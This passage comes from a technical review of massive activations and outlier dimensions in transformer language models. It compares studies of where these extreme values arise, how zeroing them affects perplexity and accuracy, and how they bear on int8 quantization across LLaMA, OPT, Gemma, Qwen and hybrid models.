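Fine-tuning also leaves the dimensions in place. Sun and colleagues found that massive activations had largely the same positions and values in the chat versions of LLaMA2 and Mistral, although the fine-tuned Mixtral lost those at newlines. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B share dimension 2070, which Sun and colleagues took as a hint that Mixtral's developers may have started from Mistral's weights.

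#### Sudden or gradual

Sun and colleagues found that massive activations appear abruptly in LLaMA2 models, first showing up in the output of layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B, layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B and layer 9 in LLaMA2-70B. In LLaMA2-7B they then stay almost constant until layer 30 of 32. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also describes them appearing abruptly within one layer.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues identified the blocks responsible by examining each block's output separately.

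| Model | Layers | Blocks that write the values | Blocks that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32 | feed-forward, layer 2 | feed-forward, layer 31 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 40 | feed-forward, layer 4 | feed-forward, layer 39; attention, layer 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | feed-forward, layers 4 and 5 | feed-forward, layer 27; attention, layer 28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | feed-forward, layer 7 | feed-forward, layers 35 and 36 |
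| Qwen3-14B | 40 | feed-forward, layer 7 | attention, layer 40 |

The blocks in between typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to these dimensions, so the original values persist until a late block adds similar values with the opposite sign. Dimension 1415 of LLaMA2-7B stays large for nearly 30 layers because of a single write.

### How a feed-forward block produces the value

Raman and colleagues found that massive activations in gated models first arise where the feed-forward block multiplies its two branches. The down projection then writes them into the hidden state. In GPT-2, which has a plain feed-forward block, they first arise just after the GELU function. In both designs, the extreme value appears inside the block before it reaches the hidden state.

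Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain why so few dimensions and tokens are involved. For the affected tokens in LLaMA2-7B, the Swish function in the gate branch leaves its input almost unchanged. With the notation used earlier, in which $W$, $V$ and $W_2$ are the gate, up and down projections, the output in hidden dimension $k$ is then roughly

$$y_k \approx \sum_i (xW)_i\,(xV)_i\,(W_2)_{ik}.$$

This is a quadratic function of the normalized row $x$. In the dimensions with massive activations, a single direction $s$ accounts for most of it, so that

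$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(x\cdot s)^2.$$

The number $\lambda_k$ depends only on the weights and is very large for a few values of $k$, so the outlier dimensions are few and fixed. The direction $s$ is nearly the same for all of these dimensions, so they become large together and in fixed proportions. The factor $(x \cdot s)^2$ depends on the token. Because of the square, a token with a tenth of the alignment gets a hundredth of the output, and most tokens get almost none.

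The starting token aligns well with $s$ because it can attend only to itself, which means the attention block applies the same linear transformation to it in every text. Periods and newlines attend mostly to themselves in early layers, which has a similar effect. Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute this self-attention to the tokens' embeddings, which point in nearly the same direction as the RMSNorm gains and so are unusually large after normalization.

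*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* gives a similar account of LLaMA2-7B, starting from the weights. It defines an activation outlier as a value more than 1,000 times the mean magnitude. The down projections of layer 2 and the last two layers contain extreme weights, which always match the hidden dimensions of the activation outliers. Tokens with outliers at the down projection's input always have them in the hidden state too, and 95% of the outliers in the hidden state are at tokens that receive extreme amounts of attention. The perfect matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because such a strict threshold leaves few values to match.

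The paper also follows the values into layer 3, where the affected tokens have large entries in positions 58 and 122 of their query and key vectors. Attention scores are products of queries and keys, so these tokens attract much of the attention. The paper describes the later cancellation as progressive, whereas Sun, Canziani and colleagues call it abrupt and attribute it to one block in this model. This disagreement concerns only the last few layers.

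### Spikes inside gated blocks

In *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs*, Yang, Kim and Kim (2024) looked for outliers inside the blocks as well as in the hidden state. They ran models on 512 texts from C4 and recorded the largest activation magnitude at the input to each weight matrix.

In models with gated blocks, Yang and colleagues found activation spikes in the early layers where the hidden state becomes large and in the late layers where it returns to normal. They found no comparable spikes at the inputs to the weight matrices of models with plain blocks, although these models also develop very large hidden states.

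Normalization helps explain this contrast. It shrinks a value in the thousands before it reaches the attention projections and the first feed-forward matrices, but in LLaMA nothing normalizes the product of the two feed-forward branches before it reaches the down projection.

Gating therefore affects where spikes are visible, but massive activations can occur without it. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a LLaMA-style model with plain GELU blocks instead of gated ones, the largest activation was 3,369, compared with 3,818 for the gated version.

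The spikes also occur at only a few tokens. Yang and colleagues found them at tokens such as BOS, a newline or an apostrophe. The first newline or apostrophe in a text has the largest value, and later occurrences have modest ones. Massive activations in the hidden state occur at much the same kinds of token.

To measure the damage, Yang and colleagues ranked the matrices by how far the largest token's input exceeds the median token's. They then quantized the inputs of only four matrices, taken from the top, middle or bottom of the ranking.

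| Model | Perplexity in 16-bit | Top four quantized | Middle four quantized | Bottom four quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 7.37 | 11.77 | 7.38 | 7.40 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 6.84 | 15.09 | 6.84 | 6.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.35 | 69.45 | 8.35 | 8.36 |
| Gemma-7B | 10.85 | 85.83 | 10.94 | 10.87 |

Counting parallel projections as one, LLaMA2-7B has 128 weight matrices, and four of them (about 3%) cause most of the problem. Targeting only four matrices would work poorly in OPT-6.7B, where the striped columns appear in every attention input that Lee and colleagues plotted.

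Yang and colleagues recorded one maximum per matrix or per token, so their measurements cannot show whether the spikes stay in fixed dimensions. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* finds spikes in a limited set of dimensions, but these belong to the feed-forward block's wider inner table. They do not correspond one to one with hidden dimensions, so a count of outlier dimensions should not mix the two.

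### Raman and colleagues' dimension table

Raman and colleagues list the two largest massive activations in five models, all at the first token. In the table below, the cancelling value is the sum of the values they report for the last two layers, or for the last layer alone where they report only one.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Value in an early layer | Cancelling value in the last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
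| LLaMA3.2-3B | 588 | −328 | 250 |
| | 1016 | −303 | 263 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 788 | −301 | 300 |
| | 1384 | −275 | 274 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4743 | −1,211 | 1,239 |
| | 2100 | −708 | 765 |
| GPT-2 | 1591 | −450 | 447 |
| | 506 | −389 | 403 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 458 | −9,057 | 11,867 |
| | 2570 | −5,757 | 7,256 |

The dimensions for LLaMA2-13B are the same two that Sun and colleagues found. In three of the five models, the early and late values nearly cancel. In Qwen2.5-7B, the late values are about 30% too large, possibly because two early blocks write the values in this model, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues found, and the table may include only one of them.

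To separate the values a block produces from those it inherits from earlier blocks, Raman and colleagues removed the residual connections from every layer. The large values in the middle layers of LLaMA-13B disappeared, while those in the early and late layers remained. They call the inherited values "fake" massive activations and the newly produced ones "true". Removing every residual connection changes the whole computation, but the result agrees with the block-by-block measurements.

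#### Checking the table against the text

Several details in the paper conflict, though none changes the main finding:

- The text places the first massive activations in the first layer of every model, but the detailed appendix example comes from layer 2 of LLaMA3.2-3B.
- The text places the early value of LLaMA-13B in layer 2, while a figure caption places it in layer 4. Both Sun and colleagues and Sun, Canziani and colleagues support layer 4.
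- The model labelled GPT-2 has a massive activation in dimension 1591. Only the largest GPT-2, with 1,600 dimensions, is wide enough.
- The value of 328.25 in LLaMA3.2-3B is negative in the main table and positive in the appendix. The positive cancelling value in the last layer fits the negative sign.

#### Removing the spike before or after the down projection

Raman and colleagues also set the massive activations to zero at two points in the feed-forward block. The table gives the resulting perplexity on WikiText.

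| Model | Original | Removed before the down projection | Removed after the down projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 5.57 | 6.24 | 1,138,151 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 6.94 | 7.15 | 21,601 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.36 | 4.37 | 1,309,212 |
| GPT-2 | 14.80 | 14.83 | 14.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.52 | 6.64 | 71,836 |

Raman and colleagues conclude that removing massive activations before the down projection is almost harmless. That holds for LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, but the perplexity of LLaMA3.2-3B on C4 rises by 37%, from 10.79 to 14.77. They got similar results when they replaced the values with a mean instead of zero. This doesn't conflict with Sun and colleagues' finding that a mean preserves performance, because Raman and colleagues used the mean of the whole table, which is likely near zero, while Sun and colleagues used the average of the massive activation itself.

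One perplexity in these results is probably a copying error, because the same value, 1,301,562.25, appears with the table mean for both LLaMA3.1-8B on C4 and LLaMA2-13B on WikiText. The collapse after the down projection does not depend on that value, since it occurs on both datasets in every LLaMA and Qwen model.

The large gap between the two removal points is puzzling, because removing the spike before the down projection should also remove the massive activations after it. The appendix suggests an explanation. In layer 2 of LLaMA3.2-3B, the product of the two branches has one value of −499 and another of −37. Removing the −499 value reduces the two largest outputs from 328 and −303 to 24 and −22. Both shrink by a factor of about 13.6, so their proportions stay the same.

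The smaller value therefore seems to write to the same two dimensions in the same ratio. RMSNorm then divides the row by its root mean square, so the next block receives mostly the relative sizes of the entries. Two entries above 20 could still dominate the first token's row after normalization if its other entries are small. On this reading, Raman and colleagues reduced the massive activations below the formal threshold of 100 without removing their effect. Zeroing the outputs after the down projection would remove the pattern entirely.

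### The two families side by side

The table compares the outliers that do the most damage to int8 quantization in each family.

| | OPT-style | LLaMA-style |
|---|---|---|
| Module | Inputs to the attention projections and the first feed-forward matrix | Input to the down projection, then the hidden state |
| Layers | Every layer in the OPT-6.7B heatmaps | Spikes in a few early and late layers, with massive activations in the hidden state between them |
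| Tokens | Most tokens | The starting token and, in some models, delimiters or words with little meaning |
| Dimensions | A few columns | Two in LLaMA2-7B (1415 and 2533) and two in LLaMA2-13B (2100 and 4743) |
| Perplexity with one int8 step per row | 10.86 to 20.02 (6.7B) | 5.47 to 5.58 (7B) |

LLaMA models also have channel-wise outliers, so the division is not absolute. In the LLaMA models that Raman and colleagues tested, these columns first appear after the normalization in the first layer, before any massive activation exists. LLaMA3.2-3B also uses them. Its perplexity rose from 7.83 to 61.95 when they averaged out the normalization gains more than two standard deviations from the rest, but only to 8.04 when they did the same to an equal number of random gains.

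OPT may also have massive activations. Sun and colleagues include four OPT models in their layer-by-layer plots and describe the same rise and fall in all model families. But the plots show only the three largest magnitudes and the median in each layer, so a reader cannot tell whether an extreme entry is isolated or part of a column of large entries. Sun and colleagues also leave OPT out when they group models by which tokens have massive activations.

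#### Why both use fixed dimensions

In both families, the weights determine which dimensions are large, so these dimensions stay the same across texts. In OPT-style models, a large LayerNorm bias shifts its dimension at every token. In LLaMA, the feed-forward mechanism multiplies a fixed $\lambda_k$ by a factor that depends on the token and is close to zero for most tokens, so the fixed dimension is large at only a few tokens.

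After normalization, the two kinds of outlier can be about equally large. In LLaMA2-13B, the first token's activations include entries of 1,264 and 781 and have an RMS of about 21. RMSNorm scales those two entries to about 61 and 38 before the gain, and an ordinary entry of 0.4 to 0.02. The most common outlier dimension in the 13-billion-parameter fairseq model has a median of −58. But that dimension is about that large at roughly 1,500 tokens of a 2,048-token text, while LLaMA2-13B has its two large values at one token.

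This also explains why int8 with one step per row does so little harm to LLaMA. In the first token's row, the step would be about 0.48, which rounds every ordinary entry to zero, but little is lost because those entries were already tiny. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that once the early block has written the massive activations, the rows of different tokens that have them point in almost the same direction, so the ordinary entries there carry little information. In OPT, the same rounding would damage the rows of ordinary words.

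### Diffusion models

A diffusion language model fills in masked tokens over several steps, and each token can attend to those on both sides. In *Quantization Meets dLLMs*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) plotted the inputs to the weight matrices in two versions of LLaDA-8B and in Dream-7B, and found both kinds of outlier. Some values are fairly large across all tokens, though slightly smaller than in ordinary decoders. Others are extremely large and occur at the input to the second feed-forward matrix, as in LLaMA.

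In diffusion models, the extreme values occur at more tokens than in ordinary decoders. Lin and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it fits the account of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, in which a decoder's starting token is special because it can attend only to itself. No token in a diffusion model has that restriction. Lin and colleagues' evidence is limited to plots from a single pass over one batch of text, and they give no count of the tokens or dimensions involved.

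### Hybrid linear-attention models

Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. Linear attention instead summarizes the earlier tokens in a state of fixed size. Hybrid models use linear attention in most layers and full attention in the rest. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* that massive activations in these models rise just before each full attention layer and often fall after it.

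One study tested ten 24-layer models, covering five kinds of linear attention at two sizes each. Every model has two full attention layers. In 500 texts, the study followed the token that attracts the most attention and found the layer where its largest entry peaked. In every model, this layer came just before a full attention layer in at least 99.4% of cases, compared with 9.1% for a randomly chosen layer.

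Ordinary tokens also peak there in 41% to 94% of cases, so the location alone is weaker evidence than it seems from those figures. The height of the peak better separates ordinary tokens from those that attract the most attention. For the latter, the peak is on average 1.9 to 28 times as high as in any earlier layer of the same stretch, compared with at most about 1.5 times for ordinary tokens.

With more full attention layers, the spikes merge. The layers between spikes retain 5% to 47% of the spike's height when one layer in 12 uses full attention, and 78% to nearly 100% when one in three does. The pattern then approaches LLaMA's long plateau. Su and colleagues saw the same organization in 12 public models with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters, from the Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families.

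The spikes affect performance. Su and colleagues set the four largest entries of the first token's row to zero before each full attention layer. Across six models, average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. In two of the models, they also tried zeroing four random entries instead, and accuracy stayed near normal.

The evidence that spikes occur in fixed dimensions is weaker here than the evidence that they occur at particular layers and tokens. The main measurements track one token's largest entry at each layer, whichever dimension it is in. Su and colleagues traced a single fixed dimension through one spike in a 1.3-billion-parameter model, where layer 11 wrote the value and the next full attention layer largely cancelled it. In LLaMA, one early write stays in the same dimensions through most of the network. A hybrid model with isolated spikes writes again before each full attention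 layer, so counting which dimensions spike across its layers could test whether separate writes use the same ones.

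## Evidence from surveys of many models

Surveys apply one measurement to many models, so they can show how common a pattern is, while tracing explains a few models in detail. Five surveys from 2024 to 2026 cover most of the well-known open model families. They show that massive activations are common and large values often recur in a few dimensions, but that models differ greatly in how much they depend on them. None reports a concentration share, although two include enough information to calculate limits on it.

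### Massive activations in 18 models

Most of the evidence about how models use massive activations came from LLaMA2, so Owen and colleagues repeated Sun and colleagues' main experiment on 18 models, 13 with gated feed-forward blocks and 5 with plain ones. They kept the original definition of a massive activation.

For each model, they found the layer where massive activations first appear, set those values to zero and let the rest of the computation continue. The table shows perplexity on WikiText before and after zeroing, with and without a BOS token. "None" means they found no massive activations.

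| Model | Feed-forward block | With BOS, intact | With BOS, zeroed | Without BOS, intact | Without BOS, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | plain | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.22 | 30.21 |
| Phi-2 | plain | 64.40 | 64.30 | 62.13 | 62.26 |
| OPT-6.7B | plain | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.97 | 10.98 |
| Falcon-7B | plain | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.88 | 117.27 |
| Falcon-2-11B | plain | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.87 | 5.29 |
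| LLaMA-2-7B | gated | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.12 | 8,115 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | gated | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 | 7,365 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | gated | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.28 | 22,145 |
| Mistral-7B | gated | 4.99 | 26 million | 5.00 | 1.8 million |
| Phi-4 | gated | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.06 | 6.18 |
| OLMo-7B | gated | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.10 | 9,014 |
| OLMo-2-7B | gated | 5.76 | none | 5.73 | none |
| Gemma-7B | gated | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 310 million | none |
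| Gemma-2-2B | gated | 8.05 | 101.73 | 57.14 | none |
| Gemma-2-9B | gated | 6.38 | 7.09 | 122.60 | none |
| Gemma-3-1B | gated | 9.79 | 10.21 | 11.67 | 11.72 |
| Gemma-3-4B | gated | 6.88 | 172.25 | 8.47 | 266.79 |
| Gemma-3-12B | gated | 5.49 | 5.52 | 14.35 | 15.87 |

With the BOS token, 17 of the 18 models have massive activations. Zeroing them raises perplexity at least tenfold in nine models and by about 11% or less in the other eight. LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity rises from 5.13 to 8,977. Mistral-7B's rises above roughly 32,000, the perplexity it would have if it guessed uniformly among its tokens. OPT-6.7B's stays at 10.99.

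Whether a model uses gating does not reliably predict whether its perplexity will rise. Perplexity hardly changes in four of the five models without gating, but it rises tenfold in the fifth, Falcon-7B. It also hardly changes in the gated models Phi-4, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-12B. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would get worse.

Zeroing massive activations tended, weakly, to do more damage in models where they emerge suddenly. Gemma-7B is an exception, since its largest values spike in the last layer, yet it is damaged the most. The tendency may partly result from how the experiment was done. In OPT and Phi-2 the values build up over many layers, so zeroing them at the first layer where they count as massive removes only what has accumulated by then, and later layers can add more. Zeroing them again after every layer would show whether OPT works without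 its massive activations or rebuilds them.

The OPT result also doesn't apply to OPT's outlier columns, because Owen and colleagues zeroed only a few single entries. When Dettmers and colleagues zeroed whole columns at every token in fairseq models that resemble OPT, perplexity rose by 600% to 1,000%.

Owen and colleagues also tried replacing the massive activations with their average value instead of zero. They computed the averages on 100 texts from a different dataset, separately for the starting token and for all other tokens. With the BOS token included, WikiText perplexity stayed almost the same in every model. This is good evidence that the values act as constants in the nine models that zeroing damages, but weaker evidence for the other eight, which perform almost as well with zeros.

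#### Fixed dimensions and variable tokens

Owen and colleagues report that massive activations are few and occur in "very few fixed embedding positions" across 17 models. They do not list the positions or give a count for each model, so they support fixed dimensions with a general statement, not a measurement that others can check.

The tokens where massive activations occur are less predictable. Sun and colleagues found these activations mostly at starting tokens, delimiters and words with little meaning, but Owen and colleagues also found them at ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold" in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B.

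#### OLMo-2 and the definition

OLMo-2-7B is the only model surveyed that showed no massive activations in either setting. The earlier OLMo-7B has them and depends on them heavily, since setting them to zero raises its perplexity from 7.14 to 15,550. A model family can therefore lose its massive activations from one version to the next. The two versions differ in both training data and normalization, so comparing them cannot show which change mattered.

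Whether a model has massive activations also depends on its median activation. Owen and colleagues trained a LLaMA-style model with a billion parameters, with and without a method that rescales the weights to keep their variance near a target. The method cut the largest activation from 1,416 to 235, but the median also fell, from 0.8 to 0.2. The largest activation was still more than 1,000 times the median, so the model counts as having massive activations.

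### Gemma and the BOS token

Without a BOS token, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B have no massive activations by this definition, and they predict text much worse. Gemma-7B's perplexity rises from 6.40 to 310 million, and Gemma-2-9B's from 6.38 to 122.60. In every model outside the Gemma family, removing the BOS token changes perplexity by less than 4%.

The loss of massive activations does not seem to explain why these Gemma models fail without the BOS token. When the token is present, zeroing Gemma-2-9B's massive activations raises perplexity only to 7.09, compared with 122.60 when the token is removed. The corresponding figures for Gemma-3-12B are 5.52 and 14.35. The BOS token must therefore do something for these two models that zeroing the massive activations at one layer does not undo. In Gemma-2-2B, however, zeroing does more damage than removing the token.

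The Gemma-3 models keep their massive activations without the BOS token, although the values are much smaller and less constant. Replacing the values with their average in this setting raises Gemma-3-12B's perplexity on the web-text dataset C4 from 24.91 to 26.75.

In most other models, the first token can produce massive activations even if it isn't a special token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that almost any token in the vocabulary produces them when it comes first in a LLaMA or Qwen model. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that a massive activation emerges even in Qwen3-4B, which has no dedicated starting token. The row that contains this activation keeps nearly the same direction across texts from several tasks.

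This is stronger evidence for fixed dimensions than a test in which every text begins with BOS, because BOS makes the first row identical every time. A row dominated by a few extreme entries can keep its direction only if those entries stay in the same dimensions and proportions. However, the evidence covers only one model and a handful of inputs.

The BOS setting can therefore change a survey's results. A survey that omits the token would list three of the Gemma models as having no massive activations.

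### Outlier dimensions in the last layer

In most models, late blocks cancel massive activations before the output. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, instead examined which values are large in the last layer. They gave eight models 50,000 passages of 100 words from WikiText and recorded the last layer's activations at the final token, where the model predicts the next word.

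They ranked all the recorded magnitudes in the layer and called the top 1% extreme. An outlier dimension is one whose median value is extreme, so it has an extreme value in at least half of the passages. This definition includes channel-wise outliers and excludes dimensions that are large for only a few inputs.

The table gives the number of outlier dimensions in each model and the share of next words the model predicts correctly before and after the researchers set those dimensions to zero. The last column is calculated from the definition, as explained below.

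| Model | Hidden dimensions | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, outlier dimensions zeroed | Possible share of extreme values in the outlier dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 5,120 | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 35–70% |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 34–68% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 15–29% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 5,120 | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 23–47% |
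| Qwen2.5-14B | 5,120 | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 37–74% |
| OPT-13B | 5,120 | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 4–8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8–17% |
| StableLM-2-12B | 5,120 | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 22–45% |

In every model, fewer than 1% of the dimensions are outliers. Zeroing them lowers accuracy by 4.7 to 19.2 percentage points in six of the models but has little effect on OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changes accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

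#### What the dimensions do

Macocco and colleagues conclude that in five of the eight models, the outlier dimensions push the model towards common words. When they kept only the 36 outlier dimensions of Pythia-12B and zeroed the other 5,084, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. Without the outlier dimensions, it predicted 11,116 different tokens instead of 7,504.

Outlier dimensions push token scores the same way regardless of context. A model scores every token in its vocabulary before choosing one, and each dimension adds to or subtracts from each score. Even when Pythia-12B correctly predicts "States", its outlier dimensions add about 5 to the score of "the", but the other dimensions add enough to the score of "States" to outweigh this.

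OPT-13B has four outlier dimensions whose values average 29 standard deviations above the layer's mean. Their contributions to the scores roughly cancel, which explains why zeroing them has so little effect on accuracy.

The result for common tokens is the opposite of what Puccetti and colleagues found in BERT, which predicted common tokens more often after they removed its outlier dimensions. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the studies used different types of model and different rules for choosing dimensions.

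#### Why these are not massive activations

Macocco and colleagues give several reasons to treat massive activations as separate from outlier dimensions. Massive activations occur only at particular tokens, are even more extreme, number about four or fewer per model, and are most prominent in the middle layers. When they applied the stricter test from *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, which requires a value more than 1,000 times the mean, no activation in the last layer of any of their models passed. However, they recorded only the final token of each passage, so they could not have detected a spike at the starting token. Their main argument does not depend on this test, since late blocks usually cancel the spikes anyway.

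#### Fixed across texts, but not across layers

By definition, each outlier dimension is large in at least half of the passages, so the positions are fairly stable across texts. They are much less stable across layers, and most of the last layer's outlier dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers. In all of the eight models except OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B, the last layer also has many more outlier dimensions than the layers before it, so its count is not a reliable estimate for the rest of the network.

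The positions of the outlier dimensions also change during training. Macocco and colleagues examined Pythia-12B at different training steps. At step 4,000 it had 38 outlier dimensions, but only 11 of them were among the 36 in the final model. At step 64,000 it had 21, of which 18 were in the final set.

In trained models, unusual weights often belong to outlier dimensions. Of the 39 biases in Pythia-12B's final LayerNorm that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, 20 belong to outlier dimensions, while fewer than one would be expected by chance. The output weights of the last feed-forward block show a similar overlap. In OPT-13B, only the feed-forward weights show this overlap.

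#### Calculating the share

Macocco and colleagues do not report a concentration share, but their definition sets limits on it. With $d$ dimensions and $N$ passages, the layer contains $dN$ values, and exactly 1% of them count as extreme. Each of the $k$ outlier dimensions has between $N/2$ and $N$ extreme values. The share of extreme values in those dimensions is therefore

$$\frac{0.5\,k}{0.01\,d} \;\le\; C_k \;\le\; \frac{k}{0.01\,d}.$$

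The most extreme 1% of activation values in OPT-13B would fill 51 hidden dimensions, so its four outlier dimensions can hold at most 8% of them. In Llama-3-8B, the 12 outlier dimensions can hold at most 29%. The outlier dimensions could hold most of the extreme values only in Pythia-12B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, which each have between 28 and 38 such dimensions.

These figures are low mostly because the threshold is low. The cutoff is always the top 1% of a model's values, so ordinary dimensions supply many of the extreme values in a model such as OPT-13B. Its four outlier dimensions are so much larger than the rest that they could account for almost all of the extreme values under a higher cutoff. The figures do not contradict the 2022 claim, which uses a fixed magnitude of 6, but they show how much that claim depends on the threshold.

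### Int8 damage in one model out of six

*Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs* compares OPT-6.7B, Llama-1 7B, Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, Mistral-7B and Command-R 35B. All six models have one or two main outlier dimensions and a few minor ones, but plain int8 conversion damages only OPT-6.7B. The presence of outlier dimensions therefore does not predict damage. Their size may matter more, since OPT-6.7B has the largest outlier values of the six.

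Because the int8 test uses a separate step size for each token, it mainly detects columns with large values for most tokens. The conclusion about Mistral-7B depends heavily on the test. This survey finds that Mistral-7B has the smallest maximum outliers and describes it as nearly immune to them, but the model's perplexity rises to 26 million when Owen and colleagues zero its massive activations.

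The count of one or two dimensions comes from plots. The researchers averaged activations over sequences of 2,048 tokens at the attention output projection and the last feed-forward matrix of every layer, then marked the top and bottom 1% of values. To make the plots readable, they merged neighbouring dimensions into groups of 32, or 64 for Command-R, so one visible stripe could contain several outlier dimensions. The averaging could also hide large values that occur at only a few tokens.

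#### Calibration text

Many quantization methods first run sample text, called a calibration set, through the model to see how large its activations get. The survey tested whether the choice of text matters. One calibration set was ordinary web text, another was random punctuation, and others were the same 2,009 sentences in different languages, with at most 32 sequences per language.

With 4-bit weights, OPT-6.7B did markedly worse after calibration on random punctuation and on most languages not written in the Latin alphabet, while the other models hardly changed. With a method that stores both weights and activations in 8 bits and shifts some of the quantization difficulty from activations to weights, no calibration set made a clear difference to any model.

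These tests are relevant to the claim that outliers stay in fixed dimensions across texts. OPT-6.7B's activation patterns varied across languages, while those of the newer models stayed very similar. OPT-6.7B thus had the least stable patterns of the six, although it belongs to the family most closely associated with fixed outlier columns. The plots do not show whether its main columns move or only weaker ones appear and disappear.

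The researchers suspect that OPT's outliers come mainly from its training in fp16, since the other models used bf16. This explanation fits the Cohere experiments, but comparing six finished models cannot test it because the models differ in many other ways.

### The largest values in newer models

*Model Internal Sleuthing*, a study of how 25 models represent words and grammar, also measured activation sizes. The largest value is about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

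The study also counted the independent directions needed to explain 90% of the variance in the hidden state. In the middle layer, one direction is enough for Qwen2.5-1.5B, GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, while Llama-3.1-8B needs 2,051 and OLMo-2-7B needs 2,279. These counts are not concentration shares, because a single direction can combine several hidden dimensions, but they show that a few extreme values can dominate the whole table in some models.

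The BOS token probably explains much of the contrast with Llama, because the study recorded activations only at nouns, verbs and adjectives. The usual tokenizers for GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 add nothing before the text, so a noun, verb or adjective can be the first token and carry the massive activation. Llama's tokenizer adds a BOS token, which the study did not record. This explanation does not apply to OLMo-2-7B, in which Owen and colleagues found no massive activations at any token.

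#### The 2026 survey

Chen and colleagues ran the largest survey, with 24 models in its main analysis and about 19.5 million tokens of text. They recorded the largest magnitude in the hidden state and in several places inside each layer. To check whether a few unusual texts had determined the result, they repeated the measurement for four models on random subsets of 1,000 texts, and the maximum varied by at most about 10%.

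The survey counts 20 of the 24 models as having massive activations, but two of the 20 are hard to confirm from the published figures. The definition requires a value 1,000 times the median of its row. Gemma-2-2B's listed peak of 2,992 is only 59 times its row's median, and Qwen3.5-27B's peak of 167 is 742 times. The table lists the largest value in a layer, so the qualifying value may be at another token in the same layer.

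A model's size alone does not predict its maximum activation. Gemma-3-27B reaches 696,320, more than ten times the largest number fp16 can store, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B reaches 132. Within a family, larger models usually have larger maxima. The maximum can rise or fall between generations. Qwen's rose from version 2.5 to 3, then fell sharply in 3.5. In 22 of the 24 models, the largest value is in the hidden state rather than inside a block.

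Chen and colleagues state that their maximum is not a test for fixed outlier dimensions. Their survey shows how large the values get, but not how many dimensions contain the large ones.

### Which surveys can be compared

| Survey | What counts as an outlier | Where it measured | Models | Number of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen and colleagues | Above 100 and at least 1,000 times the hidden state's median | Hidden state at each layer | 18 | "Very few", with no count per model |
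| Macocco and colleagues | A dimension whose median value is in the layer's top 1% | Mainly the last layer, at the final token | 8 | 4 to 38 |
| *Outliers and Calibration Sets* | Top and bottom 1% of averaged activations | Attention output projection and last feed-forward matrix in every layer | 6 | One or two main ones and a few minor ones, from plots |
| *Model Internal Sleuthing* | No threshold, only the largest magnitude | Hidden state at each layer, at selected words | 25 | Not counted |
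| Chen and colleagues | Above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median of the token's row | Hidden state, block outputs, gates and final normalization | 24 | Not counted |

Owen et al. and Chen et al. use the most similar definitions, although they take the median over different sets of values. Both find massive activations in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Owen et al. found them in these two models only when the input included the BOS token, so Chen et al. probably included it too.

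Two surveys also found similar maximums for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Chen and colleagues measured 7,968, and *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports about 8,000.

The dimension counts are not comparable, so the differences between them tell us little about the models. Macocco and colleagues found four outlier dimensions in OPT-13B, using one layer, one token per passage and a cutoff relative to that layer. Dettmers and colleagues found seven in the fairseq model of the same size, using a fixed cutoff and a rule about how many layers and tokens a dimension must affect. The "one or two" for OPT-6.7B comes from averaged plots of different activations.

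### Limits on the concentration share

No survey reports what share of all above-threshold values falls in the top few dimensions. Only the last-layer limits above and the percentiles that Chen and colleagues list for each model give some indication. In the layer they tabulate for Gemma-2-9B, the 90th percentile is 6.11 and the 99th is 16.4.

If these percentiles cover every entry in that layer's hidden state, any six of Gemma-2-9B's 3,584 dimensions contain only 0.17% of the entries, so they could hold at most 1.7% of the values above 6.11 and at most 17% of those above 16.4. Most of the outliers at these thresholds in this table must therefore be in other dimensions. In Qwen3-8B the top 1% starts at 4.05, so fewer than 1% of the values exceed 6, and six dimensions could hold nearly all of them or very few.

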